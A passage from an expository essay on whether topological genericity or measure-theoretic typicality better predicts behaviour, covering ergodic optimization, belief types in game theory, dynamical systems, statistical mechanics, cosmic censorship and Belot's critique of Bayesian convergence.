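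Both theorems are true because Lipschitz functions are negligible among continuous ones. The sawtooth argument for nowhere differentiable curves also shows that Lipschitz functions are meager. The argument that curves with continuous slopes are shy also works for Lipschitz functions, with the square root of the distance to a fixed point as the probe. So a theorem about almost all continuous rewards, in either sense, can be false for every Lipschitz reward.

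Keeping the Lipschitz functions and using the uniform distance would not help, because the same sawtooth argument shows that this space is meager in itself, like the space of reward functions with rational entries. Both "the best behavior is a cycle" and its negation would then be topologically generic.

### Rewards between Lipschitz and continuous

One might expect cycles to become less typical as the rewards become rougher, but the pattern is less simple. Jiang, Li and Sun (2026), in *Typical periodic optimization and freezing phase transition*, studied rewards on infinite sequences of zeros and ones, where each step deletes the first symbol. This resembles the doubling map, which deletes the first binary digit of $x$. They limit how much a reward can differ between two sequences at distance $t$ to a multiple of $\omega(t)$, where $\omega$ satisfies the *Dini condition*

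$$\int_0^1 \frac{\omega(t)}{t}\,dt < \infty.$$

The condition keeps the total difference in reward finite when one path approaches another at a geometric rate.

For some such $\omega$, Jiang and colleagues found an open set of rewards whose best behavior follows the Fibonacci sequence $0100101001001\ldots$, generated by repeatedly replacing 0 with 01 and 1 with 0. This behavior is not a cycle, because the sequence never becomes periodic, and it does not fill the space either, because the sequence never contains two 1s in a row. Since the set is open, the behavior stays best under any change to the reward that is small enough in the distance that goes with $\omega$.

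In the same space, a reward of 0 for sequences that begin with 0 and $-1$ for the rest makes the constant sequence of zeros best. That sequence also stays best under small changes to the reward, because each departure from it lowers the total reward by at least 1 and the possible gain per visit is bounded. So neither "a cycle is best" nor its negation is topologically generic in this space, and neither is prevalent, since no nonempty open set is shy.

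Yet cycles are typical again in the larger space of *Walters functions*, for which two paths that stay close for any number of steps collect nearly the same total reward. Anthony Quas and Jason Siefken, in *Ergodic Optimization of Super-continuous Functions in the Shift* (2011), report that Bousch proved this counterpart of Contreras's theorem. Every Dini reward is a Walters function, but the two spaces have different distances, and an open set in the smaller space need not be open in the larger one.

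Prevalence gives the same answer as topology for Lipschitz rewards on systems of sequences that avoid a finite list of forbidden blocks. In the 1990s, Brian Hunt and Edward Ott conjectured from numerical experiments that the best behavior is a cycle for almost every choice of parameters in a family of rewards. Bochi and Zhang (2015) proved a version for rewards that depend very weakly on distant symbols, in *Ergodic optimization of prevalent super-continuous functions*. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025) treated analytic rewards on the circle in *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*. Hao, Koval and Li (2026) then proved, in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, that every reward in a prevalent set of Lipschitz rewards on sequences with finitely many forbidden blocks has a single best cycle that survives small changes.

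Hao and colleagues add random noise to the reward and sort cycles by length and by how close they come to an earlier state before closing. Where a cycle comes close, one can cut it into two shorter cycles whose averages together nearly match the original's. Noise makes near-ties between sufficiently different cycles unlikely, which rules out most candidates. This theorem settles more than Morris's result on prevalent uniqueness, which guarantees one best behavior but does not determine whether it is a cycle.

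### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists face a similar choice when they describe what players believe. Suppose two players each decide whether to attack. A player who attacks gets a payoff of $\theta$ if the other also attacks and $\theta - 1$ if not, while a player who does not attack gets 0. An action is *rationalizable* if it remains after we repeatedly eliminate actions that are not best responses to any belief about the other player's remaining actions. If it is common knowledge that $\theta = 0.4$, both actions are rationalizable, since each player wants to do what the other does.

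Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game shows how fragile this is. Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to be $-0.4$ or $0.4$, and only the first player learns which. If it is $0.4$, the players' computers exchange automatic messages and confirmations, each of which is lost with probability $\tfrac12$. If $\theta = -0.4$, the first player doesn't attack. A second player who receives no message assigns probability $\tfrac23$ to that case, and so doesn't attack either. At every later stage, a player assigns probability $\tfrac23$ to the other player being one stage behind. If players at that earlier stage don't attack, the expected payoff from attacking now is at most $0.4 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac4{15}$. By induction, nobody attacks, however many messages arrive. But if the other possible value is $1.2$ instead of $-0.4$, attacking at that value has a positive payoff even when the other player doesn't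 attack, and a similar induction makes everybody attack.

A player's *type* is the hierarchy of their beliefs about $\theta$, about the other player's beliefs about $\theta$, and so on. In the *product topology*, two types are close if their beliefs nearly agree up to some high level. A player's type after a million messages is therefore very close to the type that has common knowledge of $\theta$. Weinstein and Yildiz prove in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that the types with only one rationalizable action form an open and dense set in this topology, provided each action is the best choice for some value of $\theta$ whatever the other player does.

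This makes prediction harder, because around the common-knowledge type there are both open sets of types that must attack and open sets that must not. An observer who knows finitely many levels of belief, with some error, can't rule out either. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that the result may fail under other topologies or under measure, and that it shouldn't be taken to mean that few types have several rationalizable actions.

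Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, define closeness by behavior instead. For each game and action, they measure the smallest loss a player must tolerate for the action to count as rationalizable. Two types are close in their *strategic topology* if these losses are close, game by game. In the mail game with $-0.4$, attacking requires tolerating a loss of $\tfrac4{15}$ after any positive number of messages, but no loss under common knowledge. The mail game's types therefore don't approach common knowledge in this topology.

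Under the strategic topology, types with a unique rationalizable action are no longer dense, because some open sets consist entirely of types with several rationalizable actions. The common-knowledge type at $\theta = 0.4$ lies in such a set, since each action is strictly better than the other if the opponent also takes it.

In *Critical Types*, Ely and Pęski (2011) call a type *critical* if it is sensitive to beliefs at arbitrarily high levels. They prove that a type is critical exactly when it has common belief in some nontrivial event. According to *Uniform topologies on types* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2010), noncritical types are comeager in the product topology, but all finite types are critical. Ely and Pęski show that every type in the type spaces economists commonly use is critical, so the generic result applies to none of those models.

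Changing the space can matter as much as changing the topology. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, enlarge the space to include types that reason only to a finite depth. In this larger space, some types that reason to unlimited depth, and are almost certain that everyone else does too, still have several rationalizable actions after small changes in beliefs.

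### Letting behavior choose the topology

One could argue that the subject matter decides the topology. If small errors in a description should have small effects on predictions, cases should count as close only when they lead to similar behavior. The mail game makes this view attractive, because a topology in which a million messages is close to common knowledge is a poor guide to what players do. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) finds the coarsest topology under which equilibrium outcomes vary continuously with the players' information, and describes closeness in it directly in terms of beliefs. Two information structures are close if it is very likely that the players have nearly common knowledge that their beliefs under one are close to their beliefs under the other.

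But defining a topology by behavior partly determines which behavior is generic. Dekel and colleagues note that the open sets with several rationalizable actions follow directly from the definition. If nearby types must behave alike, a type with two strictly good actions must have neighbors with the same two actions. Weinstein and Yildiz defend the product topology because it represents what an outside observer can learn. An observer who can check only finitely many levels of belief still can't tell a million messages from common knowledge, even if behavior differs greatly between the two cases.

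"Similar behavior" can also be defined in more than one way. The strategic topology compares types one game at a time, and finite types are dense but meager in it. If types must instead behave similarly in all games at once, finite types are nowhere dense, as Chen and colleagues prove. Dekel and colleagues had argued that finite types are not dense in this stricter topology, but their argument relied on a proposition that *“Topologies on types”: Correction* refutes with an example.

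The games also need a limit on payoffs. Without one, as in theorems on full surplus extraction, any two types behave very differently in some game. Dekel and colleagues conclude that behavior is then continuous only in the discrete topology, in which every set is open. In that topology, a generic property would have to hold without exception, as with the 0/1 reward functions.

In ergodic optimization, whether the behavioral criterion calls for the uniform or the Lipschitz distance depends on what "behavior" means. If it means average reward, the uniform distance is enough, because with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the reward, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. The uniform distance is also usually enough if behavior means where the agent spends its time. Jenkinson and colleagues show that the set of best behaviors varies continuously under the uniform distance at exactly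 the rewards with only one best behavior, and such rewards are comeager. The 1,001-step cycle, for example, stays within 0.01 of $\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac23$ at all but five steps. The Lipschitz distance is needed only if behavior means the exact cycle the agent repeats.

The kind of error in a reward also matters. If the reward's values and slopes are both close enough to those of the intended reward, and the intended reward lies in Contreras's open dense set, the two rewards have the same best cycle. If the designer knows only that the values are close, a Lipschitz reward will still typically have a best cycle, but the designer may be unable to tell which one.

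## Typical behaviour in dynamical systems and physics

Researchers can run many dynamical systems on a computer or observe them in a laboratory to see whether category or measure better predicts their behaviour, but nobody directly observes the best cycle of a Lipschitz reward.

### Circle maps

Vladimir Arnold studied a simple model of an oscillator that receives a small push on every round. Its phase $x$ is an angle, and each step changes it to

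$$f(x) = x + \omega + \varepsilon\sin x \pmod{2\pi},$$

where $\omega$ is the advance per step without a push and $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the push. Hunt and colleagues cite this family against topological genericity. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the values of $\omega$ that give a stable cycle form an open dense set, but their total length tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

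The widest interval of such values consists of those within $\varepsilon$ of zero, where the fixed-point equation $\omega = -\varepsilon\sin x$ has a solution. Inside this interval there are two fixed points, and at one of them the slope $1 + \varepsilon\cos x$ is below 1, so nearby phases converge to it. The interval covers a share $\varepsilon/\pi$ of the circle. A similar calculation gives a stable cycle of length 2 when $\omega$ is within about $\varepsilon^2/4$ of $\pi$, a share of $\varepsilon^2/(4\pi)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two shares are 3.2% and 0.08%, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ they are 0.32% and 0.0008%. The intervals for cycles of length $q$ have widths of order $\varepsilon^q$ at most.

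The intervals are dense because the long-run average advance per step rises continuously with $\omega$ and stays constant over an interval whenever it reaches a rational multiple of $2\pi$. The map has a stable cycle on each of these intervals, and the average isn't constant on any others.

For most other values of $\omega$, when $\varepsilon$ is small, a change of coordinates turns the map into a plain rotation by some angle $\alpha$, and the phase never repeats. To a first approximation, finding these coordinates means solving $u(x+\alpha) - u(x) = g(x)$, where $g$ is the push with its average removed. In terms of the strengths of $u$ and $g$ at frequency $k$,

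$$u_k = \frac{g_k}{e^{ik\alpha} - 1}.$$

The denominator is a *small divisor*, nearly zero whenever $k\alpha$ is close to a multiple of $2\pi$. The push $\sin x$ has only one frequency, but better approximations introduce others. If $\alpha/2\pi$ is Diophantine, the divisors shrink no faster than a power of $k$, and Arnold could bound the $u_k$, but if it is a Liouville number, the $u_k$ can grow without limit.

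Small divisors also determine whether the map $z \mapsto e^{2\pi i\alpha}z + z^2$ of the complex plane acts like a rotation near zero. Carl Ludwig Siegel proved that it does for almost every $\alpha$, and Hubert Cremer proved that it doesn't for a comeager set of $\alpha$.

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and someone draws $\omega$ uniformly at random, the phase will nearly always drift around the circle. But an engineer who tunes the oscillator to the frequency of the push chooses an $\omega$ near zero, inside the widest locking interval, and will see it lock.

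### Random starting points

The doubling map deletes the first binary digit of $x$ at each step, so its orbits behave like sequences of coin tosses. The share of time an orbit spends below $\tfrac12$ tends to $\tfrac12$ for almost every starting point, but has no limit for a comeager set of starting points.

The map $z \mapsto e^z$ of the complex plane gives a starker contrast. A theorem of Michał Misiurewicz implies that a comeager set of starting points have orbits that come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. Mikhail Lyubich and Mary Rees proved, however, that almost every orbit accumulates only on the orbit of zero, which is 0, 1, 2.72, 15.2, about 3.8 million and so on.

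The reason is that orbits rarely jump from far away to a moderate distance from zero. If a point has real part 100, the next point lies at distance $e^{100}$ from zero. Unless its direction is almost exactly vertical, its real part is enormous in absolute value. If the real part is positive, the orbit moves even further out. If it is negative, the following point is extremely close to zero, and the orbit then stays near the orbit of zero for many steps. A dense orbit needs nearly vertical directions infinitely often, and their probability shrinks too fast for that.

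A similar split occurs among the parameters of the logistic map, which sends $x$ to $4\lambda x(1-x)$. By another theorem of Lyubich, for almost every $\lambda$ the long-run frequencies converge from almost every starting point. But Berger (2026), in *Emergence in dynamical systems*, describes a set of $\lambda$ with positive length in which, for the topologically generic $\lambda$, the frequencies from almost every starting point fail to converge and keep returning close to those of every stationary distribution the map has. Berger asks whether systems whose statistics are extremely hard to describe can robustly fill a set of parameters with positive measure. If so, repeating the same experiment could give different averages.

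In each of these examples, a random draw gives the behavior that is typical in the sense of measure. This is hardly independent evidence for measure, because "random" here already means drawn from a density. Starting points can also come from a process that has no density. For example, on a computer that stores $x$ with 53 binary digits, the doubling map reaches exactly zero within 53 steps from every starting point, even though the set of real starting points that ever reach zero is both null and meager.

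### Infinitely many attractors

A *sink* is a stable cycle that attracts all nearby points. In the 1970s Sheldon Newhouse found open sets of smooth surface maps in which a topologically generic map has infinitely many sinks. According to *Fractal geometry of non-uniformly hyperbolic horseshoes* (2013), this makes it very hard to predict where a randomly chosen point will end up. The result also depends on the topology, which determines what it means for two maps to be close. In some families, a generic map has finitely many sinks if closeness involves only first derivatives, but Newhouse's phenomenon occurs if it also involves second derivatives.

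Newhouse's construction starts from a saddle, a cycle that attracts points along one curve and repels them along another. If the two curves touch without crossing, and the map shrinks areas near the saddle, a small change to the map can create a sink near the point of contact. Newhouse found regions of the space of maps in which removing one contact always leaves others. For every $N$, the maps with at least $N$ sinks therefore form an open dense set in these regions, so the maps with infinitely many sinks form a comeager set there.

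In a family with one parameter, however, each new sink exists only on a short parameter interval. Berger and De Simoi (2014), in *On the Hausdorff dimension of Newhouse phenomena*, use the fact that this interval has length about $1/\sigma^2$ if distances grow by a factor $\sigma$ during one round of the saddle cycle. Suppose that distances double at every step and there are $2^n$ cycles of length $n$. Their sinks then occupy a total length of about $2^n/4^n = 2^{-n}$, and all those with $n \ge N$ occupy about $2^{1-N}$. For every $N$, these intervals with $n \ge N$ cover all parameters with infinitely many such sinks, so those parameters form a null set.

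But this argument covers only *simple* sinks, whose cycles pass the point of contact once. Anton Gorodetski and Vadim Kaloshin proved that a prevalent map near such a contact has only finitely many sinks that pass it a limited number of times. Berger and De Simoi show that the set of parameters with infinitely many sinks of any kind has Hausdorff dimension at least $\tfrac12$. An interval has dimension 1, and any set with a dimension below 1 is null, so this bound doesn't determine whether the full set is null. Hunt and colleagues list Newhouse's parameters as comeager but null, which is correct for the set that the construction produces.

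Berger later showed that having infinitely many sinks can also be common in a sense that involves measure. Following Kolmogorov, some mathematicians call a property typical if it holds for almost every parameter of a topologically generic family of maps. Charles Pugh and Michael Shub conjectured that having finitely many attractors is typical in this sense. Berger (2014) refuted this in *Generic family with robustly infinitely many sinks* by constructing an open set of families in which a topologically generic family has infinitely many sinks at every parameter in a fixed range. The theorem covers invertible maps in three or more dimensions and surface maps that need not be invertible.

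The proof uses contacts that change very slowly with the parameter. For instance, if we replace a parameter $a$ by $a^3$, moving $a$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the map only as much as moving the original parameter from 0 to 0.001. A sink created by a slow contact can therefore persist over a much wider range of parameter values.

Berger's result holds for an open set of families, though, not for every family through an open set of maps. Berger points out that other families through the same maps might have finitely many sinks at almost every parameter. Berger, Crovisier and Pujals (2021), in *Germ-typicality of the coexistence of infinitely many sinks*, partly removed this dependence on the family. They found open sets of surface maps, again not necessarily invertible, in which every topologically generic family has infinitely many sinks for all parameters close enough to zero. How close depends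 on the family, so the remaining parameters could still have positive measure.

Newhouse discovered that invertible surface maps can have infinitely many sinks. For these maps, *Berger domains and Kolmogorov typicality of infinitely many invariant circles* (2021) reports that nobody knows whether open sets of families like Berger's exist. Mints and Turaev prove a weaker result that includes these maps in *High order tangencies, paratangencies, and universal dynamics* (2026). Near any smooth family that enters the relevant region, there is another that has infinitely many sinks at every parameter in some ball. Such families are therefore dense, but they may not be topologically generic. The analytic case remains open.

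None of these theorems gives the probability that a laboratory system has infinitely many sinks, since physicists usually study a particular family rather than a generic one. Real systems are also noisy, and *Attractors and Time Averages for Random Maps* shows that random noise eliminates the coexistence of infinitely many sinks in a map. On a surface of finite area, all but finitely many sinks attract only tiny regions, and noise can push a point out of them.

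### Ergodic and non-ergodic systems

A gas of $n$ molecules has $3n$ position coordinates and $3n$ momenta, so its state is a point in a $6n$-dimensional phase space. If the gas is isolated, the point stays on a surface of constant energy. The motion is *ergodic* if, from almost every starting state, the point spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's share of the surface. Equilibrium states, in which the gas fills its container evenly, make up nearly all of the surface. An ergodic gas therefore spends nearly all its time in equilibrium, which is roughly how Ludwig Boltzmann explained why gases spread out.

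John Oxtoby and Stanisław Ulam proved in 1941 that ergodicity is topologically generic among the continuous, reversible, volume-preserving maps of a cube. Paul Halmos and Vladimir Rokhlin then studied all reversible measure-preserving transformations, continuous or not. If such a transformation stirs milk into coffee, it is *strongly mixing* when the share of milk in every part of the cup tends to the overall share. It is *weakly mixing* when this happens except at increasingly rare moments. Halmos proved in 1944 that weak mixing is topologically generic, and Rokhlin proved in 1948 that the strongly mixing transformations are meager. Transformations that return every point to its starting place after some number of steps are dense, so a topologically generic transformation infinitely often brings the milk back arbitrarily close to its original arrangement.

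Oxtoby and Ulam's theorem supports Boltzmann less than it seems to, because it allows small changes with arbitrarily fine wrinkles, whereas mechanical systems follow smooth equations. The KAM theorem, named after Kolmogorov, Arnold and Jürgen Moser, applies to smooth systems close to solvable ones. In a solvable system with two frequencies, each motion winds around a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. A small disturbance produces divisors of the form $k_1\omega_1 + k_2\omega_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are whole numbers, and the torus survives if the ratio of the frequencies is sufficiently Diophantine.

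For a fixed Diophantine bound, the surviving tori fill a nowhere dense set of positive volume, like a fat Cantor set. When the disturbance is small, a random starting state probably lies on one of them, although a topologically generic state does not. A system with such tori isn't ergodic, because a state that starts on one torus stays there. Since the tori survive further small smooth changes, ergodic systems are not dense among smooth systems.

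Lawrence Markus and Kenneth Meyer proved in 1974 that a topologically generic smooth Hamiltonian system on a compact phase space is neither integrable nor ergodic. A Hamiltonian system is one whose energy function determines its motion, and it is integrable if it has as many independent conserved quantities as degrees of freedom, which typically confine the motion to tori. Near its lowest energy, a generic system behaves like a set of almost independent springs, so the KAM theorem applies and ergodicity fails. Markus and Meyer's theorem therefore rules out ergodicity over some range of energies, but not necessarily at the energy of a warm gas.

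Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, argue that neither theorem defeats Boltzmann's explanation. Real gases are too far from solvable systems to satisfy the assumptions of the KAM theorem, and full ergodicity isn't necessary. They require only *epsilon-ergodicity*, meaning ergodic motion on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the states. They also answer the objection that a null set of bad starting states might be large in the sense of category. Physicists only need to show that spreading out is very likely, and bad states of measure zero don't make it less likely.

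The required $\varepsilon$ can be extremely small. When a gas of $n$ molecules starts in the left half of its container, the bad states must be rare among the states with every molecule on the left, which make up only $2^{-n}$ of the state space. For 100 molecules, that is about $10^{-30}$. Unless we know where the bad states are, $\varepsilon$ must be much smaller than this.

In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl use volume to define typicality for the states of a gas but comeager sets to define it for the gas's possible energy functions, because function spaces have no standard probability measure. They argue that epsilon-ergodicity is topologically generic among small perturbations of the Lennard-Jones model, a formula for the forces between molecules that agrees well with measurements on argon and several other gases. Even if they are right, a comeager set of energy functions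 need not have high probability, so evidence about a particular gas has to come from simulations and measurements of gases like it.

### Why physicists use the invariant measure

Hamiltonian motion preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta (Liouville's theorem). Under the measure that this volume induces on an energy surface, a set of states that occupies 1% of the surface evolves into a set that also occupies 1%. Under most other measures, the share would change with time. Physicists can therefore use the invariant measure without singling out a particular moment or choosing an arbitrary scale for the coordinates.

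If the motion is ergodic, no other invariant probability measure has a density relative to this one. Such a density would be conserved along almost every trajectory, and a conserved quantity in an ergodic system is constant almost everywhere. But *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* acknowledges the view that nobody yet knows whether realistic gases are ergodic or even epsilon-ergodic. In a system with KAM tori, we could give some tori extra weight and still have an invariant measure.

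*Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (2020) argues that invariance, even without ergodicity, is enough to make a system spend almost all its time in equilibrium. Suppose non-equilibrium states have measure $\delta$. Because the motion preserves the measure, the share of time spent out of equilibrium, averaged over all starting states, is also $\delta$. At most a share $\sqrt\delta$ of starting states can then spend more than $\sqrt\delta$ of their time out of equilibrium. If $\delta$ is one in a million, at least 99.9% of starting states spend at least 99.9% of their time in equilibrium. But all the states with the gas in the left half could be among the other 0.1%.

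In *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?*, Werndl and Frigg define equilibrium directly by the long-run share of time a system spends in a state. This definition connects equilibrium to something we can observe, but predicting how a newly prepared gas will behave still requires an assumption about its starting state.

Physicists usually assume that the preparation has some probability density that doesn't favor the bad states too strongly. This is reasonable because nobody can place molecules with unlimited precision, and because the margin is so large. The physicist Sheldon Goldstein puts the volume of all non-equilibrium states at about $10^{-10^{20}}$ of the total, so even a density $10^{1000}$ times the uniform one would leave their probability negligible.

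Systems with friction don't preserve volume. A damped pendulum comes to rest from almost every starting state, so its invariant measure puts all the probability on the resting state and doesn't describe how the pendulum is likely to start. For such systems, physicists usually assign probabilities to starting states by ordinary volume, and they have to justify this by how they prepare the system. Gradient descent resembles friction because it can pull many networks toward the same region of low error. Liouville's theorem therefore doesn't supply a measure on the goals that training produces.

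### A black hole that depends on the notion of genericity

Inside a rotating black hole, Einstein's equations allow a boundary called the Cauchy horizon, beyond which the past no longer determines what happens. Roger Penrose conjectured that this failure of determinism is not generic, an idea known as strong cosmic censorship. In its strongest form, the conjecture is that spacetime generically has no continuous extension past the horizon.

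*Diophantine approximation as Cosmic Censor for Kerr–AdS black holes* (Kehle, 2020) tests a simplified version of cosmic censorship for rotating black holes in a universe with a negative cosmological constant. Kehle replaces disturbances of spacetime with a simple wave $\psi$ and asks whether it becomes infinite at the horizon. Mathematicians had shown that the wave stays bounded in several related cases, including charged black holes that don't rotate.

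In this universe, waves outside the black hole bounce back from infinity, so they fade only as fast as $1/\log t$. Going from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ merely halves this bound. Waves at certain frequencies $\omega_j$ remain trapped especially well. If such a wave has $m_j$ oscillations around the axis and the Cauchy horizon rotates at rate $\omega_-$, the wave inside contains terms with the factor

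$$\frac{1}{\omega_j - \omega_- m_j}.$$

A smooth wave contains very little of the high frequencies, and only a tiny part of a trapped wave leaks into the black hole. For the wave to become infinite at the horizon despite this, infinitely many of the divisors must be extraordinarily small. Kehle expresses this requirement as a non-Diophantine condition on the black hole's mass and rotation, and proves that when it holds, waves from generic smooth starting data do become infinite there. The set of masses and rotations that satisfy the condition is comeager but has measure zero.

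"Generic" means something different for the starting data. If one wave $\psi$ becomes infinite, then for any other wave $\phi$, at most one value of $t$ keeps $\phi + t\psi$ bounded, because the difference of two bounded waves is bounded. The same line argument is used to prove prevalence with a probe. The theorem's result is therefore nearly measure-theoretic for the waves and purely topological for the black holes.

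Kehle conjectures that all such waves stay bounded for almost every mass and rotation, in the sense of measure. If so, this simplified version of cosmic censorship would be true for topologically generic black holes but false for almost every black hole. If the masses and rotations of black holes follow a probability density, the parameters in Kehle's theorem have probability zero. In the full theory, a black hole's mass and rotation change over time, so the disagreement could reappear in how to define generic initial data for spacetime. Our universe appears to have a positive cosmological constant, and Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk have disproved the strongest form of cosmic censorship for that case.

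## The topological objection to Bayesian convergence

In the physical examples, a probability measure described how a system starts or how someone sets its parameters. In Bayesian theory, it describes a person's degrees of belief, or *credences*. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability measure over the possibilities, and conditions it on each observation to get a *posterior*. For many questions, such an agent is certain from the start that it will eventually reach the truth. The philosopher Gordon Belot objects that the agent may fail on a comeager set of cases.

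### Why the agent expects to succeed

Suppose an agent watches an endless series of coin tosses and thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads two thirds of the time. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the share of heads tends to $\tfrac23$. If 67 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the agent's credence in $H$ is 99.7%. More generally, for every prior on infinite sequences and every Borel set $H$ of sequences, with probability 1 under the prior, the credence in $H$ tends to 1 if $H$ is true and to 0 if it is false. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* traces this result to a 1937 theorem of Paul Lévy.

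The proof uses *countable additivity* three times. This is the rule that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities.

First, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an event $C$ that depends on only finitely many tosses and differs from $H$ with probability below $\varepsilon$. Let $D$ be the event that $H$ and $C$ differ. Once the tosses have decided $C$, the credence in $H$ differs from the truth value of $C$ by exactly the credence in $D$.

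Second, the credence in $D$ probably never exceeds $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If it does, there is a first toss at which this happens, and given the tosses up to that point, $D$ has probability above $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Summing over all possible first tosses shows that the probability of $D$ is at least $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the probability that the credence ever exceeds $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Since $D$ has probability below $\varepsilon$, the credence ever exceeds $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with probability below $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

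So the credence in $H$ eventually stays within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the truth, except on an event of probability below $\sqrt\varepsilon + \varepsilon$. The third step applies this with $\varepsilon = \tfrac14, \tfrac1{16}, \tfrac1{64}$ and so on. The probabilities of these exceptional events have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many of them occur, and the credence converges to the truth.

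### A machine that may break

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) builds a prior for which this certainty looks suspicious. He mixes the fair-coin distribution with one that gives positive probability to every sequence in a countable dense set. A prior of this kind can describe a machine that may break.

A machine tosses a fair coin and displays the results. An agent assigns probability $\tfrac12$ to the machine working forever. If it breaks, the agent assigns probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ to it working for $k$ tosses, where $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and then displaying tails forever. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the display shows only tails from some toss on. Countably many sequences satisfy $H$, and they are dense because any finite string can continue with tails forever.

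Suppose the last heads came at toss $m$ and $r$ tails have followed. A machine that works forever produces this string with probability $2^{-(m+r)}$. One that breaks after $k$ tosses produces it with probability $2^{-k}$ if $k$ lies between $m$ and $m+r$, and with probability $2^{-(m+r)}$ if it breaks later. Adding these up with their weights gives the odds in favor of $H$:

$$\tfrac23\cdot 2^{\,r-m} + \tfrac13\cdot 2^{-(m+r)}.$$

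Once the display has shown a heads, the agent therefore considers $H$ more likely than not exactly when the current run of tails is longer than the entire sequence of tosses before it. If the last heads came at toss 10, the agent's credence in $H$ is about 0.1% right after that toss, 40% after ten tails and 99.85% after twenty.

If a sequence has infinitely many heads and infinitely many such runs, $H$ is false but the agent keeps coming to believe it, and so fails to converge. As with the long runs in generic coin sequences, these sequences form a comeager set because any finite string can be extended by such a run followed by a heads.

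Yet the agent assigns probability zero to this failure. If the machine works forever, the probability that such a run follows a heads at toss 10 or later is below 0.05%, and with probability 1 only finitely many such runs occur. If $H$ is true, the run of tails never ends and the agent's credence in $H$ tends to 1.

Belot proves that the same thing happens with every *open-minded* prior. A prior is open-minded about $H$ if, after any finite string, some continuation raises the credence in $H$ to at least $\tfrac12$ and another lowers it below $\tfrac12$. For each $k$, the sequences on which the agent switches sides at least $k$ times form an open dense set, so the agent switches sides infinitely often on a comeager set. A prior that isn't open-minded also fails on some sequences, because after some string its verdict can no longer change, although sequences inside and outside $H$ both remain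 possible.

### Belot's charge

Belot accuses Bayesians of "orgulity", an old word for pride, because they must be certain that they will learn whether $H$ is true. He doesn't blame them for failing, since any open-minded rule for guessing whether $H$ is true fails on a comeager set. Bayesians can be modest about other problems. For example, someone who sees only whether a coin lands heads or tails can admit that the tosses may never reveal whether it is a nickel or a dime. But no countably additive prior lets the agent watching the machine assign a positive probability to failing to learn whether $H$ is true.

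Oxtoby's result implies that every countably additive prior on these sequences gives some comeager set probability zero. Belot accepts this, but thinks one might have hoped that such sets would be obscure, and the set on which an agent's own method fails is one of them and is not obscure. He uses Baire category because spaces of hypotheses usually have a topology but no natural measure.

Belot also anticipates two replies. One treats the sequences in the failure set as mere sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that the world is a dream. He answers that observation eventually refutes every false sequence in this problem, but does not refute ordinary sceptical scenarios.

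The other reply is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot imagines a sequence that records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to Saturn's center. An astronomer may think the motion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic with a very complicated period. It would be odd if rationality required that some finite record settle the question permanently.

Forbidding open-mindedness wouldn't remove a related problem either. Suppose a Bayesian forecasts the chance of snow each day. The forecaster is certain that, in the long run, the average forecast will match the frequency of snow, both on days when the forecast is at least 50% and on days when it is lower. But this fails on a comeager set of weather sequences, because for long stretches it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

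### Generic truths and generic priors

Statisticians had met a similar conflict in the 1960s, though their hypotheses were about the chances of different outcomes rather than the sequence itself. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, compared dice with finitely and infinitely many faces. If a die has finitely many faces, the posterior converges to the true chances whenever the prior gives every ball around them positive probability. The posterior from such a prior can converge to a false distribution when there are infinitely many faces. Finitely many rolls give little information about the rarest faces, and a prior can tie strong assumptions about those faces to wrong conclusions about the others.

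A true distribution and a prior are a *consistent* pair if, as data from the distribution accumulate, the posterior converges to it with probability 1. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) reports Freedman's 1965 theorem that for a die with infinitely many faces, the consistent pairs are meager in the space of all pairs. In the topology he used, priors are close if they nearly agree about finitely many faces at a time, so a small change to a prior can greatly alter its assumptions about the rest. Joseph Doob proved, however, that each prior gives probability zero to the set of distributions with which it isn't consistent.

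Some priors are consistent whatever the true distribution is. One such prior gives the first face a random share of the total probability, the second a random share of what remains, and so on. Diaconis and Freedman note that a statistician can approximate any prior by a consistent one, by keeping the original prior on the probabilities of the first $N$ faces and dividing the remaining probability in this random way. Consistent priors are therefore dense, and someone who chooses a prior deliberately can avoid the generic failure.

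Priors that are not artificial can also be inconsistent. Diaconis and Freedman studied a prior based on one that a statistician had proposed for estimating the center of a symmetric distribution from noisy measurements. For a certain smooth error distribution with three peaks, the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, equally far from the center on opposite sides, each about half the time. The ordinary average would converge to the center. This example is a stronger reason to distrust that prior than Freedman's category theorem, because it identifies a specific error distribution for which the prior fails. Diaconis and Freedman also argue that the estimate converges to the center for a large class of error distributions with a single peak.

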